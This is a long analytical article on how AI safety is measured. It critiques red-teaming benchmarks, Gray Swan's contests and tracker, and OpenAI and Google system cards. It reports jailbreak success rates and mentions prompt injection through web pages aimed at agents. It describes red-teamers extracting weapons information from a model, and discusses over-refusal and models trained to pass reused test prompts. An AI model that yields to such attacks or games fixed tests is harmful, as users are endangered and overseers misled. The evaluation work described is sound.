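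Refusals should count as safe when measuring how often an attacker gets harmful help, as they do in the attack success rate. Leaving them out measures how well a model behaves once it engages, though the models will then be answering different sets of prompts. Neither figure can show whether GPT-4o refused too much, because all of Appen's prompts were attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that addresses this by testing harmful and harmless requests of the same type. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to refusals.

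### Private items from public contests

A fixed list can also draw on a continuing supply of human attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run 19 public red-teaming competitions since September 2024 on a site called the Arena, and these produce enough attacks to choose from. In a month-long 2025 contest on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts.

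Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from these competitions to test new models. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and the company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The tracker was still new when Whitehead (2026) covered it on December 2 in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On the chemical weapons benchmark, 5.7% of attempts succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates are 6.2% and 2.9%.

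Both benchmarks include multi-turn conversations, which Appen's prompts do not. But the tracker's overview lists no image benchmark, although Gray Swan has offered image challenges in the Arena. The tracker's results are therefore better evidence about language models and agents than about how models handle images.

Gray Swan also does business with the companies it tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for one competition this autumn. A buyer comparing models should know about these ties, though they don't make the results wrong, and some results are unflattering to sponsors.

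Human attackers are also becoming harder to find. When the Arena opened, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day. Kahn reports that models have since become much more robust and that attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. A benchmark that depends on new human attacks will become more expensive to refresh.

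### A benchmark built by software agents

Software can write new tests much faster. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes VLSafetyBencher, which builds a benchmark of 4,000 image-and-question pairs in about a week. One agent cleans a pool of roughly 300,000 images. A second writes questions about the images, and many of these questions are harmful only when combined with the picture. A third varies the wording and alters the images, and a fourth chooses the final items.

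The reported cost of $1.34 covers only fees for the model that runs the agents. The experiments also used 16 data-centre GPUs. If all of them ran for the whole 7.6 days, they used about 2,900 hours of GPU time, and most people would have to pay for that.

The last agent prefers items on which models differ. If a share $p$ of trial models respond harmfully to an item, its separability is

$$C_{\text{sep}} = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

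Separability is 1 when half the models fail and 0 when all or none do. It makes up half of an item's total score, with harmfulness at 30% and diversity at 20%. Leaving diversity aside, a prompt that defeats half the models scores 0.65 (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5), and one that defeats every model scores 0.30 (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1). The procedure would therefore tend to leave out the prompt that defeats every model, which a red team would put at the top of its report.

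The choice of items has a large effect on the results. The safest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a harmful response to 2.2% of VLSafetyBencher's prompts, and the least safe, InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, to 72.2%. Without the selection agent, this gap of 70 percentage points shrank to 40. The gap was 54 points on SafeBench and 46 on MLLMGuard, two older benchmarks. A wide gap helps rank models, but it does not mean that they differ this much in ordinary use.

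The gap in points is also a poor way to compare benchmarks. In Gray Swan's latest Arena competition, break rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt, a gap of only 11 points. Yet the weakest model failed more than 30 times as often as the strongest, as was also the case on VLSafetyBencher. And despite its 70-point gap, VLSafetyBencher does little to separate the safest models, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 all had safety rates between 93% and 98%.

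People played almost no part in judging the results. Three automated graders decided which responses were harmful, and one of them, Llama-Guard-3-8B, cannot process images. Zhu and colleagues did check 150 of the questions by hand and found that 140 combined picture and text in the intended way. But without a human-labelled sample of the responses, nobody can correct the published rates for grader error.

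Despite these differences, VLSafetyBencher and Appen give similar results for the two models they both tested. GPT-4o failed on 6% of VLSafetyBencher's prompts and received harmful ratings 9% of the time on Appen's image prompts. For Pixtral 12B the figures were 50% and 61%. This agreement is only mildly encouraging for automated benchmarks, because the two models are so far apart that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly.

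The Appen and Arena prompts are more realistic in one respect, because people wrote them while trying to get something from a model. But Appen gave its testers a guide to attack strategies, and Arena participants compete for prizes. Someone who wants to harass a former partner has different aims and may write very different prompts.

### How fixed tests age

Suppose a model fails on 30% of a list of saved red-team prompts and on 30% of new prompts of the same kind. After the developer trains it to refuse the saved prompts, it fails on 2% of those and 25% of new ones. Its safety score on the saved list rises from 70% to 98%, although new prompts still cause failures almost as often as before. Training on red-team findings is sensible, and the drop from 30% to 25% is a real improvement, but it is a mistake to measure that improvement with the same prompts used in training.

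This can also happen by accident, through contamination, when public test prompts end up in training data. AnthropicRedTeam is public and is one of the HELM Safety sets on which models now average between 92% and 94%. Models may well have become safer since people wrote those prompts, but readers can't tell from the score alone how much of it is due to familiarity with the prompts. Four of the five tests in the Artificial Analysis index are also public.

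In Anthropic's hidden-reasoning test, described earlier, protection likewise improved far more against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker that could adapt.

Keeping prompts private helps, but an evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send them through the developer's servers. The agreement between the two determines whether the developer can keep and study the prompts. Developers can also get similar attacks elsewhere. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers safety teams a continuous stream of findings for use in training. Even if none of them appear in the tracker's benchmarks, a model trained on these findings may do better on those benchmarks than against attackers with a different style. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker presenting the Arena warns that good benchmark scores can create "a false sense of security".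 The company sells an alternative to static benchmarks, but the same objection applies to its own fixed tests.

The prompts showed no obvious sign of this kind of ageing in Appen's second round, since the GPT and Claude models did worse on them by Appen's measure. Appen has since put sample prompts and responses online, which makes those samples less useful for a third round.

Tests also go out of date when products change. Kahn describes a shift from chatbots to agents that browse websites and act for their users, where an attacker may hide instructions in a web page or post an image for an agent to find. A model could pass all 726 of Appen's prompts and still fail in this setting, because each prompt is a single message from a user and doesn't test how the model handles content it finds online.

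Replacing old items keeps a test difficult but makes scores harder to compare over time. When Zhu and colleagues replaced half the eligible items in SafeBench, the average attack success rate across models rose from 22.8% to 31.8%, even though none of the models had changed. A developer who switched to the new version between two releases could easily mistake the increase for a decline in safety. To avoid this, the developer would need to run the old model on the new items, which is impossible if the old model is no longer available.

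A more direct check is to ask the original red team, or a similar one, to write new prompts from the same brief and to run both lists on both models. If the new model does much better on the old list but about the same on the new one, the developer has mostly fixed its responses to the old prompts. If it improves equally on both, the training has probably generalised, at least to attacks that this team would think of. Writing a few hundred prompts requires some of the human labour that the fixed test was meant to save, but far less than running a new contest.

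## OpenAI's system cards for image generators

OpenAI's system cards are the fullest public record of how one company's image generators score on human-written and machine-written attacks. OpenAI published a card for DALL-E 3 in 2023, but the direct comparison between the two kinds of attack comes from the March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator. Cards for Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 followed in April, September and November 2026. The 2.0 and 2.5 cards give more careful statistics but only automated scores.

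### Two metrics and three sets of prompts

For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI used two metrics. *Not_unsafe* is the share of test conversations in which the system produced no image that broke policy. *Not_overrefuse* is the share in which it did not refuse a request the policy allows. OpenAI does not specify whether the second metric covers every conversation or only those with an allowed request, so it is hard to tell how often the system would needlessly refuse an ordinary user.

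The prompts came from three sources. First, outside red teamers from OpenAI's network and Scale AI attacked the system by hand and were free to devise their own jailbreaks. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. Second, OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic conversations that probed each part of its written policies, with and without uploaded images. Third, it used text prompts based on real-world scenarios.

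OpenAI ran each set twice, once with only the filters on prompts and pictures and once with the chat model also free to refuse. With the filters alone, not_unsafe was 0.955 on the human prompts, 0.969 on the automated ones and 0.929 on the real-world scenarios. Subtracting the scores from 1 gives the failure rates:

| Prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
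|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red team | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The first row is a score on reused human prompts and has the weaknesses of such tests. It does not show the red teamers' success rate when they attacked the system, which OpenAI did not publish.

The last row is odd because the prompts that nobody wrote as attacks had the highest unsafe rate. OpenAI describes this set as representative of production traffic, but also as drawn from across its safety categories. If one in 14 ordinary requests produced a forbidden picture, people would have noticed, so the set probably contains far more sensitive requests than normal traffic. The chat model made almost no difference to the unsafe rate, perhaps because the requests sounded too mild to refuse. OpenAI gives no explanation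 and doesn't report the number of prompts.

### Were the human and automated results similar?

OpenAI concluded that the automated prompts showed "similar performance" to the human ones, and took this as further evidence that its policies were working consistently. That is a fair description of 4.5% and 3.1%. It is a poor description of the results by type of harm:

| Harm | Prompts | Examples | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
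|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Human | 1,266 | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| | Automated | 1,627 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 17.9% |
| Erotic | Human | 364 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| | Automated | 927 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | Human | 25 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| | Automated | 309 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% |

With the filters alone, human prompts for violent, abusive or hateful pictures got through about twice as often as automated ones. The gap is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 6.3 if the conversations are independent. For erotic pictures, the human rate was nearly three times the automated one, but each rate is based on only about ten unsafe pictures.

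Across the three categories combined, the filters let through 7.2% of the human prompts and 3.0% of the automated ones. A different mix of harms does not explain this gap, since giving the automated set the same mix as the human set raises its rate only to 3.4%. If the overall score is a plain average, the overall human rate of 4.5% is possible only if the human set also contains at least 1,000 conversations on other subjects, with a lower failure rate. OpenAI doesn't publish separate scores for those conversations, so the similarity it reports depends heavily on data that readers can't examine.

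The over-refusal columns may explain why the filters did worse on human prompts. For both violent and erotic pictures, the filters needlessly blocked more of the automated conversations than of the human ones, and let fewer bad ones through. The automated prompts evidently contained more of what triggers the filters, whether or not the request was allowed. A model that writes attacks from a policy document may well reuse the document's vocabulary, which a person trying to get a picture out of the system soon learns to avoid.

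Chat refusals narrowed the gap on violent, abusive or hateful pictures to 4.8% for the human set against 3.2% for the automated set. They prevented about 48 unsafe pictures from the human set and 15 from the larger automated set. The confidence interval for the remaining 1.6-point difference only just excludes zero. The claim of similarity is therefore better supported for the full safeguard stack than for the filters, but the refusals also raised over-refusal on the human prompts in this category from 8.3% to 20.5%.

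An automated grader marked the results of both the human-written and the software-written prompts. The comparison therefore tests whether people and software write equally effective prompts, and can't reveal harms that a person would recognise in an image but the grader would miss. OpenAI does not report how often this grader agreed with people.

### A score of 0.999 from 25 examples

The illicit-activities category seems to reverse the pattern, since the human prompts have a not_unsafe score of 0.999. But if the system passes or fails each of 25 examples once, the score can only move in steps of 0.04, so it could be 1.000 or 0.960 but not 0.999.

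OpenAI does not explain the 0.999 score. The over-refusal score for the same examples, 0.959, is also 0.001 below a possible value. Both scores could result from a tiny constant in the denominator, which programmers often add to avoid dividing by zero, if OpenAI then cut the results to three decimals instead of rounding them. OpenAI may instead have run each example many times, as one failure in 1,000 runs would also give 0.999.

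In either case there were only 25 different examples. Even with no failures in 25, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%, and a system that failed at the automated rate of 2.8% would pass all 25 about half the time. The human prompts are therefore almost no evidence of whether people could get pictures with instructions for weapons or theft.

### Scores for bias and for photographs of children

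The March 2025 card also has automated scores for problems that a count of policy violations would miss. To measure bias, OpenAI gave the generator prompts that didn't specify gender or race, such as "a doctor", and ran each one 20 times. For 46% of the prompts about individuals, the pictures included more than one gender, up from 35% with DALL-E 3, its predecessor. For 85%, they included more than one race, up from 52%. Men still made up 79% of the individuals, and white people made up 67%.

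The share of prompts with mixed results is a lenient measure, because 19 men and one woman count as mixed. OpenAI therefore also reports Shannon entropy, which is 0 when every picture falls into one group and 1 when the groups are equally common. The gender score for individuals was 0.27. A generator that produced 19 men and one woman for every prompt would score 0.29, so the typical result was still very lopsided. OpenAI also tested whether the generator wrongly varied the appearance of people whose looks are specified in the prompt or known from history, such as the American founding fathers. It matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

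These tests count visible attributes, so they can show that most of the doctors pictured are men, but not whether a particular picture is insulting. When professional raters overruled participants in the Adversarial Nibbler competition, the participants had been reporting insulting pictures.

The card reports separate scores for a classifier that recognises photorealistic children. OpenAI needed it because, at launch, it did not allow edits to uploaded photorealistic pictures of children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children. A fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children were something else, and it correctly identified only 78% of photorealistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. Because the card gives figures for both missed children and false labels, readers can see the downside of this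 caution, which is harder with the filters in the later cards.

### Images 2.0 and the 99% headline

Images 1.5 followed in December 2025. OpenAI's *Uus ChatGPT Images on kohal* (2025), the Estonian version of the launch announcement, describes generation up to four times as fast and more precise editing. Images 2.0 used a safeguard stack built on the same foundations and added a thinking mode, which can reason and search the web before generating an image.

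OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 gives raw counts for each stage of the test. The company generated pictures from prompts designed to break its policies, had a grader pick out the ones that violated them, and then checked whether each layer of safeguards would have caught those pictures.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
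| Violating pictures caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating pictures caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Judged by safe output, the two modes are practically identical. But that figure combines how often the generator draws something forbidden with how often the safeguards miss it:

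$$\text{unsafe output} = \text{share violating} \times \text{share missed}$$

This is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%, for instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%, for thinking mode. Thinking mode generated forbidden pictures less than a third as often because OpenAI trained it to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. When it did generate one, the safeguards were about three times as likely to miss it.

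This difference would matter if an attacker found a way to stop thinking mode from softening requests. If thinking mode then drew forbidden pictures as often as instant mode, and the safeguards still missed one in eight of them, 2.8% of outputs would be unsafe, more than three times the reported rate.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because the violating pictures probably differ between the two modes. Thinking mode may have made the blatant requests safe and left mostly subtle ones, which are harder for any filter to catch. The prompt check's fall from 77% to 48% fits this explanation. If it is right, the safeguards would do better against an attacker who found a way to get violating pictures from blatant requests again. OpenAI explains why thinking mode produces fewer violating pictures, but not why the safeguards catch a smaller share of them. Comparing the two modes on prompts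 that produced a violating picture in both would help test the explanation.

The thinking-mode sample is also less varied than its 6,944 pictures suggest. The first run of 3,112 prompts produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure the safeguards more precisely. Repeating the prompts was sensible, but many of the 464 violating pictures may come from the same few prompts.

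The counts support having two layers. If the prompt check and the image check made unrelated mistakes, about 20 of instant mode's violating pictures would get past both, and 27 did. For thinking mode, the expected number is 56 and the actual number was 58. The two checks therefore seem to share few weaknesses, at least among pictures that the grader recognised as violating.

### What the consensus grader decides

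The grader in the April test ran with high reasoning effort, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements for each picture. OpenAI does not define consensus. If all ten judgements had to agree, the grader would miss many borderline violations, while a simple majority would catch more of them. OpenAI also does not report how often the consensus matched people's verdicts.

Every later percentage depends on this step, because a picture that the grader passes counts as safe output even if it is harmful. If the grader recognised 95% of the violating pictures in instant mode and raised no false alarms, it missed about 36 in addition to the 685 it found. If the safeguards caught those at the usual rate, only one or two more would reach users. But the image check is also a model reasoning about OpenAI's policies, so it might miss the same things as the grader. If both it and the prompt check missed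 all 36, the unsafe rate would more than double, from 0.9% to 2.0%. Because a small grader error could have such a large effect, a sample of human labels would be very useful here.

The Images 2.0 card doesn't report false alarms by the safeguards. The grader passed 2,427 of the instant-mode pictures, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of these the safeguards would have blocked. In March 2025, adding chat refusals had noticeably increased over-refusal, but none of the scores in the Images 2.0 card could show a similar increase.

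OpenAI also tested the safeguards on 772 pictures in its biological-risk category. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text safeguards, but does not publish either figure.

### Images 2.5 against a rerun of Images 2.0

The September 2026 card covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, with Images 2.0 as the baseline. An unsafe picture would have reached the user on 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

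Neither improvement is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits this design because it counts only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If 30 prompts produce unsafe output only from the old model and 28 only from the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance, even if both models handled thousands of other prompts safely.

The card does not state the number of prompts, but its rounded percentages, overall and by category, fit a set of about 3,112, the same number as in April. That would mean 34 unsafe pictures from Sunburst, 44 from Flare and 51 from Images 2.0. OpenAI would need about 7,000 prompts per model, more than twice as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.64% to 1.09%.

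If those counts are right, no more than about ten prompts can have caused both Sunburst and Images 2.0 to fail, since a larger overlap would have made the difference significant. Most of Sunburst's 34 failures were therefore on prompts that the older model had handled safely. The two models may have different weaknesses, or many prompts may fail only occasionally on either model. In the second case, a red-teamer who repeated the prompts would find many more failures than appeared in one pass.

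Here are the unsafe rates by category. The last column is calculated from the card's figures, and shows how many of Sunburst's unsafe results were reaching users instead of being blocked:

| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 | Share of Sunburst's unsafe results not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 3% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% | 4% |
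| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% | 5% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% | 4% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% | 6% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% | 22% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% | 6% |
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% | 5% |

The most dramatic improvements are based on very few pictures. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts and one unsafe picture from Images 2.0, so the fall from 2.56% to zero may reflect a single picture. The fourfold improvement on sexual content is consistent with a fall from four unsafe pictures to one.

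Wrongdoing is the most worrying row because it has the highest unsafe rate for both new models and is the only category in which both did worse than Images 2.0. OpenAI correctly notes that the minor regressions are not significant, but neither are the reductions in unsafe pictures in the other categories. The safeguards blocked nearly all of the unsafe sexual results but only about four-fifths of those involving wrongdoing. The four-fifths figure may be too high, because the blocked group could include requests that would have produced a harmless picture. Wrongdoing also overlaps with the category for which the March 2025 card had only 25 human examples.

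The clearest change was in what the generators produced before any filter acted. The share of prompts that ended in a harmless picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and both rises are statistically significant. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three would look significant by chance. Twelve were significant, and many of these came in pairs because a rise in harmless pictures usually means a fall in blocked ones.

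OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors, that some categories are too small for precise results, and that the findings apply only to this fixed test set and the model and safeguard versions it tested.

### Two unsafe rates for the same model

The April test found that 0.9% of instant-mode outputs from Images 2.0 were unsafe, while the September test found 1.64% for the same model. If both tests used about 3,112 prompts, they found 27 and 51 unsafe images respectively, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce and that OpenAI does not explain.

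The September baseline's mode is unspecified, but it looks like instant mode. About 25% of its results were unsafe before blocking, close to instant mode's 22% in April and far from thinking mode's 7%. The safeguards changed more, missing about 6.6% of the unsafe results in September and 3.9% in April.

Several things could have changed between the tests. OpenAI may have written new prompts, even if their number stayed the same. It describes a consensus of ten judgements in April but does not mention one in September, and a different grader or a revised policy would change what counts as safe. The safeguards also changed over the summer. Classifiers screened requests before generation in April, and language models did so in the Images 2.5 stack, but the card does not identify which version protected the Images 2.0 baseline. The unit of counting also differs. OpenAI defined the April results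 by picture and the September results by prompt.

Changing the test moved the score of Images 2.0 by about 0.8 points, more than the 0.55-point difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst on the same test. OpenAI reran Images 2.0 on the new test, and this comparison, the only one on equal terms, weakly suggests that Sunburst is safer. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with April's 0.9% would instead suggest that it is slightly less safe. No similar rerun connects these scores to those from 2025, so the drop from 2.9% on the GPT-4o generator's human prompts to about 1% in 2026 can't be read as a threefold improvement.

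### Images 2.6 and the scale of use

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the release that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the new version generates images 50% faster and can produce GIFs.

Animation widens the threat model because a sequence of frames can show an act that no single frame does. A score from still images, such as September's 1.09%, doesn't cover acts shown only across frames.

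People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. The test prompts are far more hostile than normal traffic, so the unsafe rate measured on them can't be applied to all 4 billion. But if one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, there would be 400,000 such requests a week, and at Sunburst's unsafe rate about 4,400 forbidden images would reach users. Small differences in a system card can matter at this scale, which is another reason to run larger tests.

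### Human results after March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI published human-prompt scores for the whole system and for three kinds of harm. The April 2026 card has no such scores. Its only reported human finding about harmful pictures is a bioweapons expert's judgement that a few of them could help a novice. The September card has no human findings about harmful pictures. To assess biological and cyber capabilities, OpenAI had the models answer existing test questions in pictures that also showed their reasoning, then graded the answers. This measures whether an image model can solve the problem, not whether an expert thinks the picture would help someone dangerous.

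The safety results no longer include over-refusal, bias or human scores. OpenAI added raw counts and a breakdown by layer in April, and a baseline with significance tests in September. These improvements would have made the 2025 card much easier to interpret. They make the automated score more precise, but they don't help readers judge whether it agrees with what people find.

OpenAI may still use outside red teamers for its image generators, and its later test sets may include some of their prompts. The company says only that it designed the prompts in those sets to produce violations. Without separate scores for human-written and automated prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the human-written ones still get past the filters twice as often when they ask for violent or hateful pictures.

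OpenAI could find out with little effort. In 2025 it converted thousands of human conversations into an automated test, which it could run on Sunburst, Flare and the models that followed, alongside the automated conversations from the same year. Old prompts would probably make the new models look safer than they are, but this would affect both sets, so the gap between them would still be informative.

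## System cards for chat models that take images

When a chat model takes images as part of the prompt and answers in text, the grader judges only the text. Google and OpenAI both publish automated safety scores for such models. Google's cards also document an apparent disagreement between these scores and human red-teaming. In November 2025, its automated image score got worse, while its human red team reported that safety was as good as before or better.

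Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the safety information in Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Google's later cards contain more results, but nearly all are given either as differences from an earlier model's results or as short verbal summaries.

### How Google combines its tests

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), developers run automated and human evaluations throughout training. Automated red teaming searches for weaknesses at scale, and human specialists attack the model across all of Google's safety policies. Evaluators outside the development team then run "assurance evaluations". They share general findings with the developers but withhold the prompts, so the developers can't train the model to pass these evaluations. An internal council reviews the assurance results and decides on release.

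Withholding the prompts is a sensible precaution, because tests become less informative when they are reused. But the published numbers come from the automated development tests, and the assurance evaluations get one sentence, which describes safety as "similar or improved".

Google gives each automated result as a change from an earlier model, in percentage points. A plus sign means the new model broke policy more often. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke policy 5.6 points less often than its predecessor on prompts with images, but 3.7 points more often on text alone. With the mode off, the changes were −0.4 for prompts with images and +1.2 for text alone. Google had trained the model to refuse less, and its score for following instructions safely rose by about 30 points, so a few more violations are not surprising.

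The single figure for images covers six kinds of content: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A rise of a few points could come from any of these, and an increase in some would worry people far more than an increase in others.

### When the image score got worse

Google has reported worse image safety scores for at least two models than for their predecessors. According to *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, Gemini 2.5 Flash did 9.6 points worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on prompts with images and 4.1 points worse on text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro broke policy 3.1 points more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on prompts with images, but 10.4 points less often on text. In its summary, Google said that Gemini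 3 Pro "outperforms" its predecessor on safety overall.

Google expects its automated results to vary, so people review the answers that the grader flags. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". A false positive is a mistake by the grader, but an answer that is not egregious may still break the policy. The conclusion would therefore hold if nearly every flag was a mistake, or if nearly every flag was a real but mild violation. Google doesn't give the share of each, the number of answers reviewed or a definition of "egregious", and it did not publish the reviewed sample.

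False positives also explain the whole rise only if they make up a larger share of the new model's flags than of the old model's. Suppose the grader flags 50 of 1,000 answers from the old model and 81 of 1,000 from the new one, a rise of 3.1 points. If half the flags are wrong for both models, the true rate still rises by about 1.5 points. For the true rate to stay the same, 56 of the new model's 81 flags, or 69%, would have to be wrong, compared with half of the old model's. Google would need to review flags from both models to check this, and it does not say whether it did.

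Reviewing only flagged answers can lower the estimated violation rate but never raise it. Checking some unflagged answers would have been useful, because the graders in VLSU often missed harmful combinations of picture and text.

The human red team consisted of specialists from outside the development team. They found "similar or improved" safety compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no egregious problems when they looked beyond Google's strict policies. The model also met Google's launch thresholds for child safety.

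This is weaker evidence against the automated score than it appears. Google does not report the human results for images and text separately, so the improvement on text could hide a decline on images. The change was also small. If the violation rate rose from 5% to 8.1%, testers would need about 1,000 independent attempts on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A team that made a few hundred attempts could easily miss it and report "similar" safety.

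Google DeepMind names jailbreaks and possible degradation over long conversations as the two main risks for Gemini 3 Pro. Human testers are well placed to notice such degradation, but the card does not describe any of its five automated measures as a test of it.

### The same wording on eight cards

Google used the same sentence about manual review on all eight cards for its general-purpose Gemini models from November 2025 to August 2026. In the July 2025 version, Google DeepMind also said that the losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. That detail gives readers some basis for judging whether the violations matter.

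Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) includes the sentence even though every measure it lists improved. "Losses" there can't mean declines in the score, so it presumably means individual answers that the grader marked as failures. Every model has losses in that sense, so the sentence may well be true on all eight cards, but it would not explain why Gemini 3 Pro had more losses than its predecessor.

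The human results hardly vary either. Seven of the eight cards describe content safety as "similar or improved", and the eighth, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), describes it only as "similar". Over the same period, the automated image result ranged from 3.1 points worse to 21.7 points better. The human summaries are therefore too coarse to confirm or contradict the automated results.

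The 21.7-point improvement for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite means that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must have broken policy on at least 21.7% of the image prompts in this test, because a violation rate can't fall by more than its starting value. Nothing in the older model's card suggested a rate that high, because the card reported only favourable differences rather than absolute rates. The 2026 test may have been much harder, since Google revises its tests and warns that results on different cards are not directly comparable.

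Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's automated safety scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but its red-team results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the baselines differ, readers could not set the two comparisons directly against each other even if the red-team findings were detailed.

Small changes are just as hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro did 0.33 points better than Gemini 3 Pro on images. If the test counts every answer equally as a pass or a fail, that could be one answer in 300. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports an improvement of 2.3 points over Gemini 2.5 Flash. That improvement is more likely to be real, but nobody outside Google can check without knowing the number of prompts.

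### Five zeros in a row

From May to September 2026, the image result did not change at all. The figures below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. They are changes in the violation rate, in percentage points:

| New model | Compared with | With images | Text only | Several languages |
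|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | 0 | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | −8.14 | −0.92 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | 0 | −1.35 | −5.45 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 0 | +1.17 | −0.48 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 0 | −0.4 | +5.4 |

Five exact ties would be very unlikely if the models still failed regularly. When two models each fail independently on 5% of 1,000 prompts, they have the same number of failures only about 4% of the time. Most likely, the models now fail on almost none of these prompts. Such a test can still detect a serious decline, but it can't distinguish a model that is barely safe enough to pass from one that would withstand a much harder attack. Google doesn't comment on the zeros, and it may have harder, unpublished image tests.

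Frequent releases make it difficult to fill this gap with human testers. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists ten general-purpose Gemini models with cards dated between November 18, 2025 and October 13, 2026, the last being Gemini 4 Argon. That is about one every five weeks, and the cards for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash are 20 days apart.

One human red-team result from this period is more detailed, although it has no stated connection with images. Experts tried to get Gemini 3.7 Flash to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in two scenarios. Google DeepMind reports that some of them got accurate, usable information about every stage of both. Google judged that the model had reached an alert threshold but not its "critical capability level", partly because the average red-team score was modest and partly because experts had to steer the model to some of the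 details.

Google was thus averaging over human testers, much as a benchmark averages over prompts. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much a typical attacker would gain, and the need for expert steering matters for that estimate, but it is less suited to estimating what the most capable attacker could get. The same card's ordinary content-safety section reports "no egregious concerns" from human red teaming, so a reader who stopped there would miss the more worrying human finding.

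### OpenAI's image scores by category

OpenAI publishes actual scores instead of differences, and reruns older models for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the August update in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave them forbidden requests that combined text and an image, and measured how often the answer stayed within policy. Subtracting those scores from 1 gives these failure rates:

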